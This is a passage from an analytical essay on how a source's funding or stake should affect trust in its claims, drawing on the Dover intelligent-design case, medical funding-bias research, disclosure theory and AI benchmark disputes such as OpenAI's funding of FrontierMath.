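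The same thing happens with experts. Suppose an expert considers 1,000 claims, 500 true and 500 false. Good arguments exist for 400 of the true claims and 50 of the false ones. The expert endorses 90 per cent of the claims that have a good argument and 20 per cent of the rest, and knows nothing else about which are true.

| What the reader knows about a claim | Claims that fit | True claims among them | Probability that it is true |
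|---|---|---|---|
| The expert endorses it | 515 | 380 | 74% |
| It has a good argument | 450 | 400 | 89% |
| It has a good argument and the expert endorses it | 405 | 360 | 89% |
| It has a good argument and the expert does not endorse it | 45 | 40 | 89% |

The endorsement raises the probability that a claim is true from 50 to 74 per cent for a reader who has not seen the argument, but does not change it for a reader who has. Bias in the endorsement makes no difference to that second reader either. If a company endorsed all 1,000 claims because it profited from them, its endorsement would be uninformative, but a claim with a good argument would still be 89 per cent likely to be true.

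All of this assumes that readers can judge the argument and have seen all of it. Yudkowsky concedes that readers can never do without authority entirely. An argument for a claim may leave out contrary evidence that a good expert is more likely to know about, and some steps are hard to judge without decades of experience.

The 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy* warns against trying to settle a technical question by "sagely psychoanalyzing the personalities involved". "If technical arguments exist, they get priority", it says. This rule applies only when readers have technical arguments to weigh. If they cannot inspect the evidence, the source may be the best guide they have. The essay also advises people who lose faith in a source to doubt the beliefs they got from it, without concluding that all of them are false.

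### The dispute over the Dover ruling

Critics of the Dover decision accused Judge Jones of judging intelligent design by its supporters. DeWolf, West and Luskin (2007) made this case in *Intelligent Design Will Survive Kitzmiller v. Dover*. All three were affiliated with the Discovery Institute, though the institute had opposed the Dover policy. They argued that Jones applied a double standard by examining the religious motives of design's proponents but ignoring the anti-religious motives of some prominent defenders of evolution. Richard Dawkins had written that Darwin "made it possible to become an intellectually fulfilled atheist", and Barbara Forrest, the parents' expert witness, sat on the board of a secular humanist association. They wrote that if motives could turn a theory into a religion, courts might have to remove evolution from schools too.

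Irons (2007), in *Disaster in Dover*, replied that the order of the beliefs matters, since Dawkins became an atheist because of evolution, whereas design's proponents reject evolution because they are Christians. In *Rebuttal to Irons* (2007), DeWolf and colleagues countered that Michael Behe's Catholicism had allowed him to accept Darwin, and that Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, admitted that he had wanted to disprove religious claims. Their argument is stronger, because even if Irons were right about the order, he would only have explained why people hold their views.

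Irons also examined who funded the institute's design programme. The family of Howard Ahmanson, who had supported a group that wanted to replace secular law with biblical law, pledged $250,000 a year for three years to start it. DeWolf and colleagues called this guilt by association, and the source of the money is certainly not evidence about how blood clots.

But the critics had used the same kind of argument themselves. By their count, Jones took 90.9 per cent of his 6,004-word section on whether intelligent design is science almost verbatim from a document submitted by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the parents. The copying is a good reason to check the section carefully, but by the critics' own rule it cannot show that anything in the section is wrong.

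DeWolf and colleagues had a more substantial objection to the draft comparison. A draft of *Of Pandas and People* written before the Supreme Court's 1987 ruling already said that science could not tell whether the intellect behind life was natural or supernatural. They concluded that the book's authors had set the supernatural aside before the ruling gave them a reason to. They added that courts usually assume legislators rejected the words they deleted from a bill, and that Jones should have treated the deletion of "creation" the same way.

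The early disclaimer is evidence that the publisher did not invent this position after *Edwards*, but it is weaker than it looks. In 1982, a year before the earliest of the five drafts, the Arkansas court had rejected creation science for relying on the supernatural. The comparison with legislation fails because the revisers kept the definition and changed the term it defined. Irons points out that DeWolf and colleagues quoted the definition with its later wording, "an intelligent agency", and left out the draft's "intelligent creator".

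The two sides also disagreed about whether Jones needed to consider the science. Irons thought he did, because the board's religious motives would not have mattered if intelligent design were a legitimate scientific theory. He gave the example of a civil rights law, which is constitutional even if its sponsors believe discrimination is a sin. DeWolf and colleagues answered that a sham purpose was enough to invalidate the policy whatever its content, and under the legal tests of the time they were right. That does not make it improper for a judge to consider the science. *Prof. DeWolf's Critique of Kitzmiller* (2005) notes that courts often have to decide what category a thing belongs to, as in an Iowa case about whether a radio is a "musical instrument".

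### Koperski, Pynes and the charge of ad hominem argument

An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim instead of the claim. Koperski (2008), in *Two Bad Ways to Attack Intelligent Design and Two Good Ones*, accused critics of intelligent design of relying on such arguments, although he had doubts about the theory himself. He granted that the movement's leaders had religious motives and hoped to replace naturalistic science with a theistic kind, but asked, "So what?" One of his own professors had been a Marxist who entered academic life partly to spread his politics, and Koperski thought this gave journals no reason to think less of the professor's papers. He added that a hostile reader could dismiss Forrest's work in the same way, by citing her secular humanism. He thought it fairer to ask what the theory had achieved scientifically, and whether biology's unsolved problems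 called for such a radical change.

In *Ad Hominem Arguments and Intelligent Design*, also in *Zygon*, Pynes (2012) replied that attacking the person is sometimes justified. A jury should know if a witness will get a shorter sentence for testifying, and a shopper should be wary when a salesperson on commission praises a dress. Pynes thinks proponents of intelligent design resemble the salesperson, because many Christians believe in a "great commission", God's command to spread their faith.

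The jury has to rely on the witness's word because it cannot watch the crime itself. Behe's claims about blood clotting are different, since other biologists can examine the proteins. Pynes also gives too much weight to profit. In his example, critics may cite Cisco's profits against its views on trade with China, but may not dismiss Amnesty International, because it acts for the benefit of others. Missionaries believe they do too, so by this standard their motive should not count against them.

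Pynes is more persuasive when he points out that both sides in the evolution debate offer inferences to the best explanation, not deductive proofs. Such an inference depends on which rival explanations and evidence its author considered, and someone with a cause may leave some out. The sensible response is to look for what is missing, as the parents' lawyers did when they confronted Behe with 58 papers on the immune system.

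The ad hominem charge would be fatal to a ruling that intelligent design is not science because its supporters are religious. But Jones used the evidence about religion mainly to decide where the theory came from and why the board adopted it, which are questions about people and history. His finding that it is not science rested on three grounds, and the objections that matter are the ones that address them:

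- **Supernatural causes.** DeWolf and colleagues deny that the theory requires a supernatural designer. Koperski argues that the rule against supernatural explanations is not permanent, and gives the example of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who argued in 1870 that the uniformity of atoms pointed to a maker. These are serious objections, and they leave this ground the most doubtful of the three.
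- **The contrived dualism.** Jones held that evidence against evolution is not evidence for a designer. DeWolf and colleagues answer that intelligence is the only known cause of irreducibly complex systems. This assumes what they need to prove, because biologists dispute that evolution cannot produce such systems.
- **Failed criticisms of evolution.** DeWolf and colleagues say that scientists still disagree and that a judge should not choose between them. This does not answer the evidence from whale and puffer fish blood.

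Jones considered each ground sufficient, so his conclusion can hold even if the one about supernatural causes is rejected. A reader can assess all these arguments without knowing what anybody involved believes about God.

### Doctors who discounted good trials

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether experts who can see a study's methods still react to the name of its funder. The researchers sent summaries of trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 responded. They randomly varied each trial's rigor, at three levels, and its funding statement, which named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency) or was missing.

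The doctors recognised good methods. Their odds of prescribing a drug (the chance that they would, divided by the chance that they would not) were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. But the funder also mattered at every level of rigour. The odds were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the government had. Doctors also rated a trial as less rigorous if its summary named a company as the funder than if it named no funder, although the researchers had assigned the funding statements at random.

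The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the experiment, and its editor, Jeffrey Drazen, thought the doctors were wrong. In an accompanying editorial, *Believe the Data*, he argued that they should judge a trial by its design, the quality of its data and analysis, and the fairness of its reporting. Researchers with government grants also have a personal stake, since they have careers to advance. He also thought that doctors owe it to the patients who take risks in trials to believe the results and act on them.

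If the summaries contained everything relevant, the doctors did make a mistake, and in real life their patients would miss out on drugs that had passed good trials. But a short summary leaves a lot out. Fairness of reporting is one of Drazen's own criteria, and the Celebrex study showed that readers cannot judge it from the report alone. The experiment could not measure whether the doctors' discount was too large, because the drugs were fictional and had no true effects to compare with the doctors' judgements.

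### What outsiders can check in AI

Drazen's argument applies to much AI research. Readers who ignored everything developers publish would lose facts that nobody else can supply and many of the best tests. Somebody has to pay specialists to write hard questions and verify the answers, and the organisations willing to do so often have a stake in the results. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

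The argument is strongest for public benchmarks. If the questions, answers and scoring code are public, anyone with access to a model can rerun the test. In 2021 OpenAI released HumanEval, 164 short programming problems with automatic checks on the answers. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, added many more checks for the same problems and found that some programs that had passed the original checks were wrong. They did not need to consider OpenAI's motives to find the fault, and the improved test is just as useful to OpenAI's competitors.

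A rerun can confirm a score without showing that the benchmark measures anything important. A model might solve 164 short problems and still be poor at maintaining a large program. But readers can see that limitation by looking at the problems, so they still don't need to ask who wrote them.

### When the argument is out of sight

Benchmark developers may have good reason to keep their questions secret, since a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without having the ability being tested. But secrecy also prevents readers from noticing if the questions are too easy or some of the answers are wrong. Readers then have to trust the people who have seen the questions, so it matters who those people are.

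Unpublished runs cause a similar problem even if every question is public. Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time, a dangerous one passes 10 per cent of the time, and a reader initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be either. If the developer runs the test once and would have published any result, a model that passes is 90 per cent likely to be safe. If the developer instead does five independent runs and reports only one pass whenever there is at least one, a safe model is almost certain to get a reported pass, but a dangerous one will get one 41 per cent of the time. A model with a reported pass is then only 71 per cent likely to be safe.

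The reader sees the same report in both cases. Yudkowsky's chain no longer applies, because the developer has influenced which evidence reaches the reader. The published argument therefore does not screen off the developer, and the developer's reason to hide failures is relevant information that the report leaves out.

Thresholds in safety frameworks are harder still to judge on content alone, because readers have nothing to rerun. A company might promise extra safeguards once a model can give "substantial" help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Whether that threshold is right depends on how much help is dangerous, what the safeguards would cost and which stricter versions the company considered. Readers can assess the company's reasons like any other argument if it publishes them. With only the threshold, they are like the listener who heard the geologist's claim without the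 technical case, and they have to rely mostly on what they know about the company.

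## The case for letting origins decide how much to check

Readers can also use what they know about a company to decide what to ask it. This idea underlies a middle position between excluding sponsored work and ignoring its sponsor. On this view, a report's origin affects how strong it is as evidence, but the effect shrinks as outsiders can check more. Readers who can rerun a test in an afternoon hardly need to think about who wrote it, but if they have only a press release, they should think about its source a good deal and ask for whatever the sponsor had most reason to leave out.

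### How strong a report is as evidence

The likelihood ratio measures a report's strength. It is the probability of seeing the report if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a belief when they get new evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

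Odds of 9 to 1 are the same as a probability of 90 per cent. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A report with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and Milgrom (1981) calls such news "neutral" in *Good News and Bad News*.

In the earlier example, a safe system passes the test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 10 per cent. If the developer runs the test once and would have published either result, a published pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. A reader who began with even odds that the system was safe would now put the probability at 90 per cent.

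Suppose the developer runs three independent tests of this kind and publishes a pass if it gets one. A safe system fails all three once in a thousand times, so the developer gets a pass with probability 0.999. An unsafe system fails all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the developer gets a pass with probability 0.271. The ratio falls to 0.999/0.271, or about 3.7, and the reader should be only 79 per cent sure that the system is safe.

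The size of the discount, here 11 percentage points, depends on how many tests the developer had to choose from, which the reader cannot see. With ten tests, the reader should be 61 per cent sure. With very many, the ratio approaches 1 and the pass provides almost no evidence.

The discount applies only to reported passes. If the developer admits that all three tests failed, the ratio is 0.729/0.001, or 729 to 1 against safety. The developer's stake is no reason to discount this result, because the developer would have preferred to publish a pass. The stake can even make an admission stronger evidence. If a disinterested laboratory runs one test and reports a failure, the ratio is 9 to 1 against safety. If a developer that always runs three tests and publishes any pass reports a single failure, readers can infer that the other two tests also failed, so the ratio is 729 to 1.

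Judge Jones relied on such admissions when he quoted concessions by the school board's own experts. But readers can use the rule only if they know which result the sponsor wanted, and the quarrel over Anthropic's warnings showed how hard that can be to tell with an AI developer.

By the same arithmetic, the sponsor matters less once outsiders can check the result. Suppose a disinterested laboratory reruns the test and the system passes, which multiplies the odds by 9. The reader should now be 99 per cent sure of safety if the developer ran one test, and 97 per cent sure if it chose from three. The rerun cuts the gap between the two cases from 11 points to less than 2. A rerun would not reveal a flaw in the test itself, because both laboratories would have used the same test. Finding such a flaw requires a different check, such as reading the questions.

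### When silence is bad news

Readers who know how many tests a developer ran can infer more. Suppose they know it ran three and can prove any result it chooses to publish. The table shows what they should believe if they again start from even odds and see all three results.

| Tests passed | Likelihood ratio for safety | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% |
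| 1 | 1/9 | 10% |
| 0 | 1/729 | 0.1% |

A developer with three passes will publish all of them, because publishing two would impress readers less. Readers can therefore assume that a developer who publishes two passes failed the third test. A developer with two passes will still publish both, so that nobody thinks it had only one. If a developer publishes nothing, readers can assume it failed all three tests. A single published pass is now evidence against safety, although it was evidence for safety when the developer would publish only one pass no matter how many it had.

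Milgrom proved a general version of this result. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them or describe them vaguely, but he cannot say anything false. The buyer knows that the salesman earns more by selling more, so if he says the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may conclude that it does not exceed it by much. The salesman can always disclose everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so if the buyer's opinion is never too low, it cannot be too high either. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealment, and he discloses everything that matters. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

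The proof requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, so that, as Milgrom notes, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of AI safety reports usually can't verify that. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides on what managers tell investors, explains that when disclosure is costly, or when the manager may have no news, investors cannot take silence to mean the worst. Suppose a developer has an even chance of having run a single test, and publishes the result only if the system passes. Readers will hear nothing about 55 per cent of safe systems and 95 per cent of unsafe ones. Silence should lower their confidence that a system is safe from 50 to 37 per cent. If they knew that the test had taken place, silence should lower it to 10 per cent.

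A similar doubt applies to the publisher of *Of Pandas and People*, which went to court to keep its drafts from the parents' lawyers. A sceptic could have guessed that the drafts would damage its case, and they did. But a publisher might also resist a subpoena to avoid the expense or to keep strangers from reading unfinished work.

Silence can even be a sign of quality. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research by Bederson and colleagues, which found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while somewhat lower-rated ones did so to stand out from the worst. One explanation, from Harbaugh and To (2005), is that mediocre people have the most to gain from announcing good news that they too can achieve, so announcing it can make someone look mediocre. Harbaugh and To tested this by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings. A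 leading AI developer may likewise not bother to report a test that everyone expects its models to pass. Its silence is more worrying if outsiders know that it ran the test and that the result was in doubt.

Even when silence is bad news, readers may not treat it that way. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which some participants had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to others. They revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the recipients to react, and those expectations were right on average. Many recipients were "insufficiently skeptical" about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback. The public rarely gets such feedback about AI, because few people learn which tests a company left out.

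Rival sources can help a decision maker if their interests conflict. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a well-informed and suspicious decision maker may not need competing sources at all. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed one, but the decision maker needs less knowledge and cunning if the sources want sufficiently different things. The two sides in Dover did, so each had a reason to produce whatever the other left out. Two AI developers that both want lighter regulation fit less well. Either might expose the other's inflated benchmark score, but neither has much reason to draw attention to safety tests that both of them skip.

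### When a selected result is still informative

A reader who knows that a sponsor has picked its best result can sometimes learn more from it than from a result picked at random. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) work out when this happens by comparing a random sample with an equally large one made up of the highest results from a larger set, as when a student answers the exam questions he likes best.

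Suppose a developer reports a score instead of a pass. Each run gives the model's true ability plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 10 points. The developer runs the test three times and reports the highest score. That score will be about 8.5 points too high on average, but a reader who knows there were three runs can subtract 8.5. The corrected score is more accurate than the score from a single run, because the highest of three scores has a standard deviation of only about 7.5 points. The average of all three runs would be more accurate still, with a standard deviation of about 5.8 points.

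Selection makes the report more informative here because very large errors are rare in a normal distribution, so the best of several scores tends to fall in a narrow band. Large overestimates are more common under an exponential distribution. The standard deviation then rises from 10 points for a single score to nearly 12 for the best of three, and selection makes the report less informative. In a 2018 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues identify the Gumbel distribution as a borderline case. Picking the best result then only adds a fixed amount to the score, which an informed reader can subtract, so the sponsor gains nothing by paying for extra runs.

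Pass-or-fail results do not meet the conditions under which selection helps. In the earlier example, suppose a regulator approves every system with a published pass and rejects the others. If developers pick from three tests instead of running one, the share of safe systems rejected falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the share of unsafe systems approved rises from 10 per cent to 27 per cent. For a dangerous technology, approving an unsafe system is usually the worse mistake. This is a good reason to ask developers for scores as well as verdicts.

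The reader also needs to know how many runs there were. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about that number tends to hurt the reader, although a selected result can still be more useful than a random one. They also show that a reader may do better to allow selection than to forbid it, because a sponsor who can pick its best results has more reason to collect data. Someone who refuses to read any sponsored research gives up that benefit.

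### How medicine argued over listing the funder

Medical researchers have had to turn these ideas into a procedure. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the trials of a treatment. Its reviewers used a standard tool to rate each trial's risk of bias as low, unclear or high on six points, such as missing data and whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received the drug. In 2013 two researchers debated whether to add the source of funding as another.

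Lisa Bero, who studies bias in drug research, argued that Cochrane should add funding as an item. She cited evidence that funding is associated with bias, and said the existing items did not capture all of that bias. She said her opponents assumed that reviewers can identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly. She added that funding may bias results even when companies have paid for all the trials of a drug. A reviewer would then have no independent trials for comparison.

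Jonathan Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, replied that skilled professionals usually run company trials and follow well-documented procedures. He saw little evidence that their methods were worse or that fraud was more common. He thought the main problems were that companies left out some outcomes, did not publish some trials, and chose which rival treatment to test a drug against. For the flu drug Tamiflu, he argued that the bias was in the meta-analysis, the calculation that combines the trials, because it almost certainly omitted the negative ones. He thought it made little sense to mark the published trials as biased. Similarly, each pass in the example above is genuine, but readers are misled because they cannot see the failures.

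His other main example was the painkiller Vioxx. Its maker, Merck, funded a trial that compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen. Of the 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked there. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems but about five times the risk of a heart attack. The authors suggested that naproxen protects the heart, which would make the difference a benefit of naproxen rather than a harm caused by Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Sterne's lesson was that the results had been "staring the scientific community in the face". Readers could see the heart attacks in the results without knowing who had paid for the trial, but knowing would have given them good reason to check the explanation more carefully.

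Sterne took almost exactly the middle position, concluding that commercial funding is no reason to dismiss evidence but may be a reason to search "particularly hard" for unreported results and to examine the choice of comparison. This works well when a search can find the missing trials. Otherwise, reviewers still have to decide how much the published trials are worth, and Bero is right that a clean score on the other items is not enough to decide that.

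Cochrane did not take Bero's advice. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the five types of bias in the tool's successor, and funding is not among them. According to *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies*, the chapter on bias in Cochrane's handbook separately covers how funding and authors' conflicts of interest may affect a study's design, conduct and reporting. In 2017 Bero was still complaining that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases" (Medical Xpress, 2017).

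One item on AMSTAR 2, a checklist for judging systematic reviews, is whether the reviewers reported who funded the studies they included. The vast majority of reviewers do not report this, according to *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews*.

Without an agreed rule, some reviewers have made up their own. *Gut Microbiome-Targeted Nutrition Interventions and Growth among Children* rated trials lower if the funder owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. This test is sensible because a funder with those powers can keep a bad result out of print, unlike one that only provides money. *Effects of mesenchymal stem cells on solid tumor metastasis*, a review of animal experiments, instead marked a study down if industry had funded it or an author had declared a conflict of interest. It rated studies "unclear" if they did not mention funding or conflicts. Researchers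 who declared a conflict were therefore rated worse than those who said nothing, which is the opposite of how Milgrom's sceptical buyer would judge them.

Reviewers can also assess a trial's methods separately from its funding. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, which covers hand surgery, rated the trials with RoB 2 and then looked for associations between those ratings and the type of funding. This let the reviewers test whether funding made a difference to the methods without assuming it in the ratings.

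### Guesswork and delay

One objection is that the size of the discount is guesswork. Readers seldom know how many tests a developer ran or how often an unsafe system would pass them, so the arithmetic may only make a hunch look precise. Even trained reviewers struggle to be consistent without a clear rule. Cochrane's original tool had an open category for "other bias", where some reviewers recorded funding. *The judgement of biases included in the category "other bias"* examined 768 Cochrane reviews and found that reviewers used this category inconsistently, giving 31 types of explanation. Some wrote only "Adequate". Vague suspicion can also be too broad. CMAJ's *Cochrane review questions value of industry-funded clinical trials* (2013) warned that cautious doctors may dismiss well-run company trials along with the bad ones.

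But readers who ignore the sponsor are guessing too, because they assume that the developer ran one test and would have published any result. And a rough estimate is often good enough. If the developer ran between one and ten tests and published a pass, the system is between 61 and 90 per cent likely to be safe. The whole range is below what someone needs if they must be 95 per cent sure before releasing the system to the public, but above what they need if 55 per cent is enough, perhaps to try it on a harmless task. The exact discount matters only to people whose requirement falls inside the range, and they have the most to gain from asking how many tests there were.

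Checking can also go on forever. Anyone who dislikes a result can demand one more study, and the tobacco companies' research showed how long that can sustain doubt. Honest reviewers also get stuck. In a sample of 100 Cochrane reviews, 70 per cent included a plan to use risk-of-bias ratings to test how far the conclusions depended on weaker trials. Only 19 per cent included such a test, often because hardly any trials had a low risk of bias on every point.

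A regulator can guard against this by announcing in advance which check it wants, by when, and what it will do after each result. Suppose it will approve a system only if it is 95 per cent sure that the system is safe. A pass that the developer picked from three tests makes it 79 per cent sure. An outside rerun would raise that to 97 per cent if the system passed and lower it to 29 per cent if it failed. The regulator can therefore promise to approve after a pass, refuse after a failure, and treat a blocked rerun as a failure. Once the regulator has publicly offered a free test, the developer can no longer blame its silence on cost or claim to have nothing to report, and readers have much better grounds for treating that silence as a sign of a bad result.

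This will not work for the thresholds in a safety framework, because outsiders have nothing to rerun. They have to decide how much to discount the thresholds without a check that could correct their estimate, and the best guide is how often sponsors with a similar stake have skewed their results.

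## Whether a sponsor's stake predicts a skewed result

Medical researchers have compared thousands of sponsored and independent trials to find out how often drug companies' results favour their own products. AI has no well-known controlled study of this kind, so readers have to rely on counts of who writes the tests, a few comparisons between developers' scores and outsiders', and some well-documented disputes.

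### How large the effect is in medicine

In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Lundh and colleagues expressed each difference as a risk ratio, which is the rate in the sponsored studies divided by the rate in the others. The confidence intervals show how far chance could plausibly have shifted each ratio.

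| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the product worked, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful, which makes this evidence harder to apply to AI safety, where the most important tests are for danger.

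Lundh and colleagues looked at whether the trials' methods could explain the gap. Sponsored and other trials did about equally well on most of the standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks could not explain the gap. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, had made the same point in her dispute with Sterne over Cochrane's checklist.

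A ratio of 1.27 does not by itself determine how much to discount a sponsored result. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and an independent trial gives a favourable result for 80 per cent of the drugs that work and 20 per cent of those that don't. Half of all independent trials will then be favourable, and someone who reads a favourable one can be 80 per cent sure that the drug works. Now suppose a company runs two such trials of each drug and publishes only the better result. It will report a favourable result for 66 per cent of its drugs, which is 1.32 times the independent rate and close to what Lundh and colleagues found. Someone who reads one of these favourable reports should be 73 per cent sure that the drug works, so the discount is 7 points. If the extra favourable results all came from drugs that don't work, a ratio of 1.27 would leave the reader only 63 per cent sure, a discount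 of 17 points.

The ratio may also include differences that are not bias. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in, and those drugs would do well whoever tested them. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

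Across all the drugs, Oostrom found that a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Observable features of the trials, such as their length, the dose and how ill the patients were, did not explain the difference. Most of it arose because sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their drug looked good. The effect shrank when she added unpublished trials to the data, and it was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

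Oostrom's results support both sides of the earlier dispute. The main problem was missing trials, as Sterne argued, and a reviewer could not detect it by grading the published ones, as Bero argued. Oostrom also confirmed that companies test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker rivals, so not all of Cochrane's ratio is bias.

The amount of control a company has may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded by industry alone, and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Both figures are high partly because these were the most cited trials, and researchers tend to cite successes.

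But a stake does not always push results in the expected direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, and found that those without industry money reported larger benefits. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials has good reason to want accurate animal results. Yet despite reporting smaller benefits, the studies with industry money more often had conclusions in favour of the statin (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 without it), although this difference could be due to chance.

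### Who writes the benchmarks and who picks them

Researchers have not measured a sponsorship effect like Oostrom's in AI, but they have counted how often developers choose and write their own tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2 per cent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 per cent appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

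Of the people who wrote these benchmarks, 43.9 per cent worked in industry and 39.0 per cent in academia. Among the benchmarks that Western developers used, the industry share was 52.3 per cent, and 64.5 per cent for those published in 2025. Developers wrote all or part of 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had created.

These figures show who wrote the benchmarks and which ones developers chose, but they don't measure bias. A developer might use a benchmark that nobody else does because its model has an unusual purpose, or because the benchmark is new. Finding out whether developers pick tests on which their models do well would require comparing the scores they announced with the ones they left out, which outsiders rarely see. The evidence of a trend towards industry benchmarks is also weak. The sample contains only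 benchmarks that developers still used in 2025, and older academic benchmarks may have fallen out of use at a different rate from industry ones.

Baack and colleagues have better evidence that developers use benchmarks loosely. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but developers presented it as a programming test in only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that mentioned it. In others, they called it a test of reasoning or of "Cost-efficient Intelligence". In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 per cent of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report. Developers who ignored such errors were careless about accuracy, but that isn't the same as skewing the results, because wrong answers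 in a shared test can lower any company's score.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over an AI benchmark's sponsor concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, hired mathematicians to write the problems, kept them secret, and announced the benchmark in November 2024. Existing models solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25 per cent.

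Epoch AI revealed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known, according to Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The institute then set out the terms of the deal in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

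- **Ownership.** OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- **Access.** OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems (test questions whose answers the developer does not get). It would receive those problems without the solutions.
- **Testing.** Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
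- **Disclosure.** Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it in public. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

The agreement did not bar Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them more systematically.

Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch AI, said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. He also said that the holdout set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but Epoch AI was still finalising that set, so nobody had used it to check o3's score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but wrote that he and his colleagues could not vouch for OpenAI's results until they had done their own evaluation (quoted by the economist Paul Romer in *A Harsh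 Lesson About the World of Tech*). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful".

The secrecy was a fault whatever o3's true score was. People who read about the result before the disclosure would have thought that OpenAI had been tested on someone else's benchmark, when it had commissioned the benchmark and had most of the answers. A promise not to train on the problems also didn't rule out other uses, such as testing several versions of a model on them and keeping the best one, although an OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used the problems to guide o3's development at all.

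### Why o3's lower score does not show cheating

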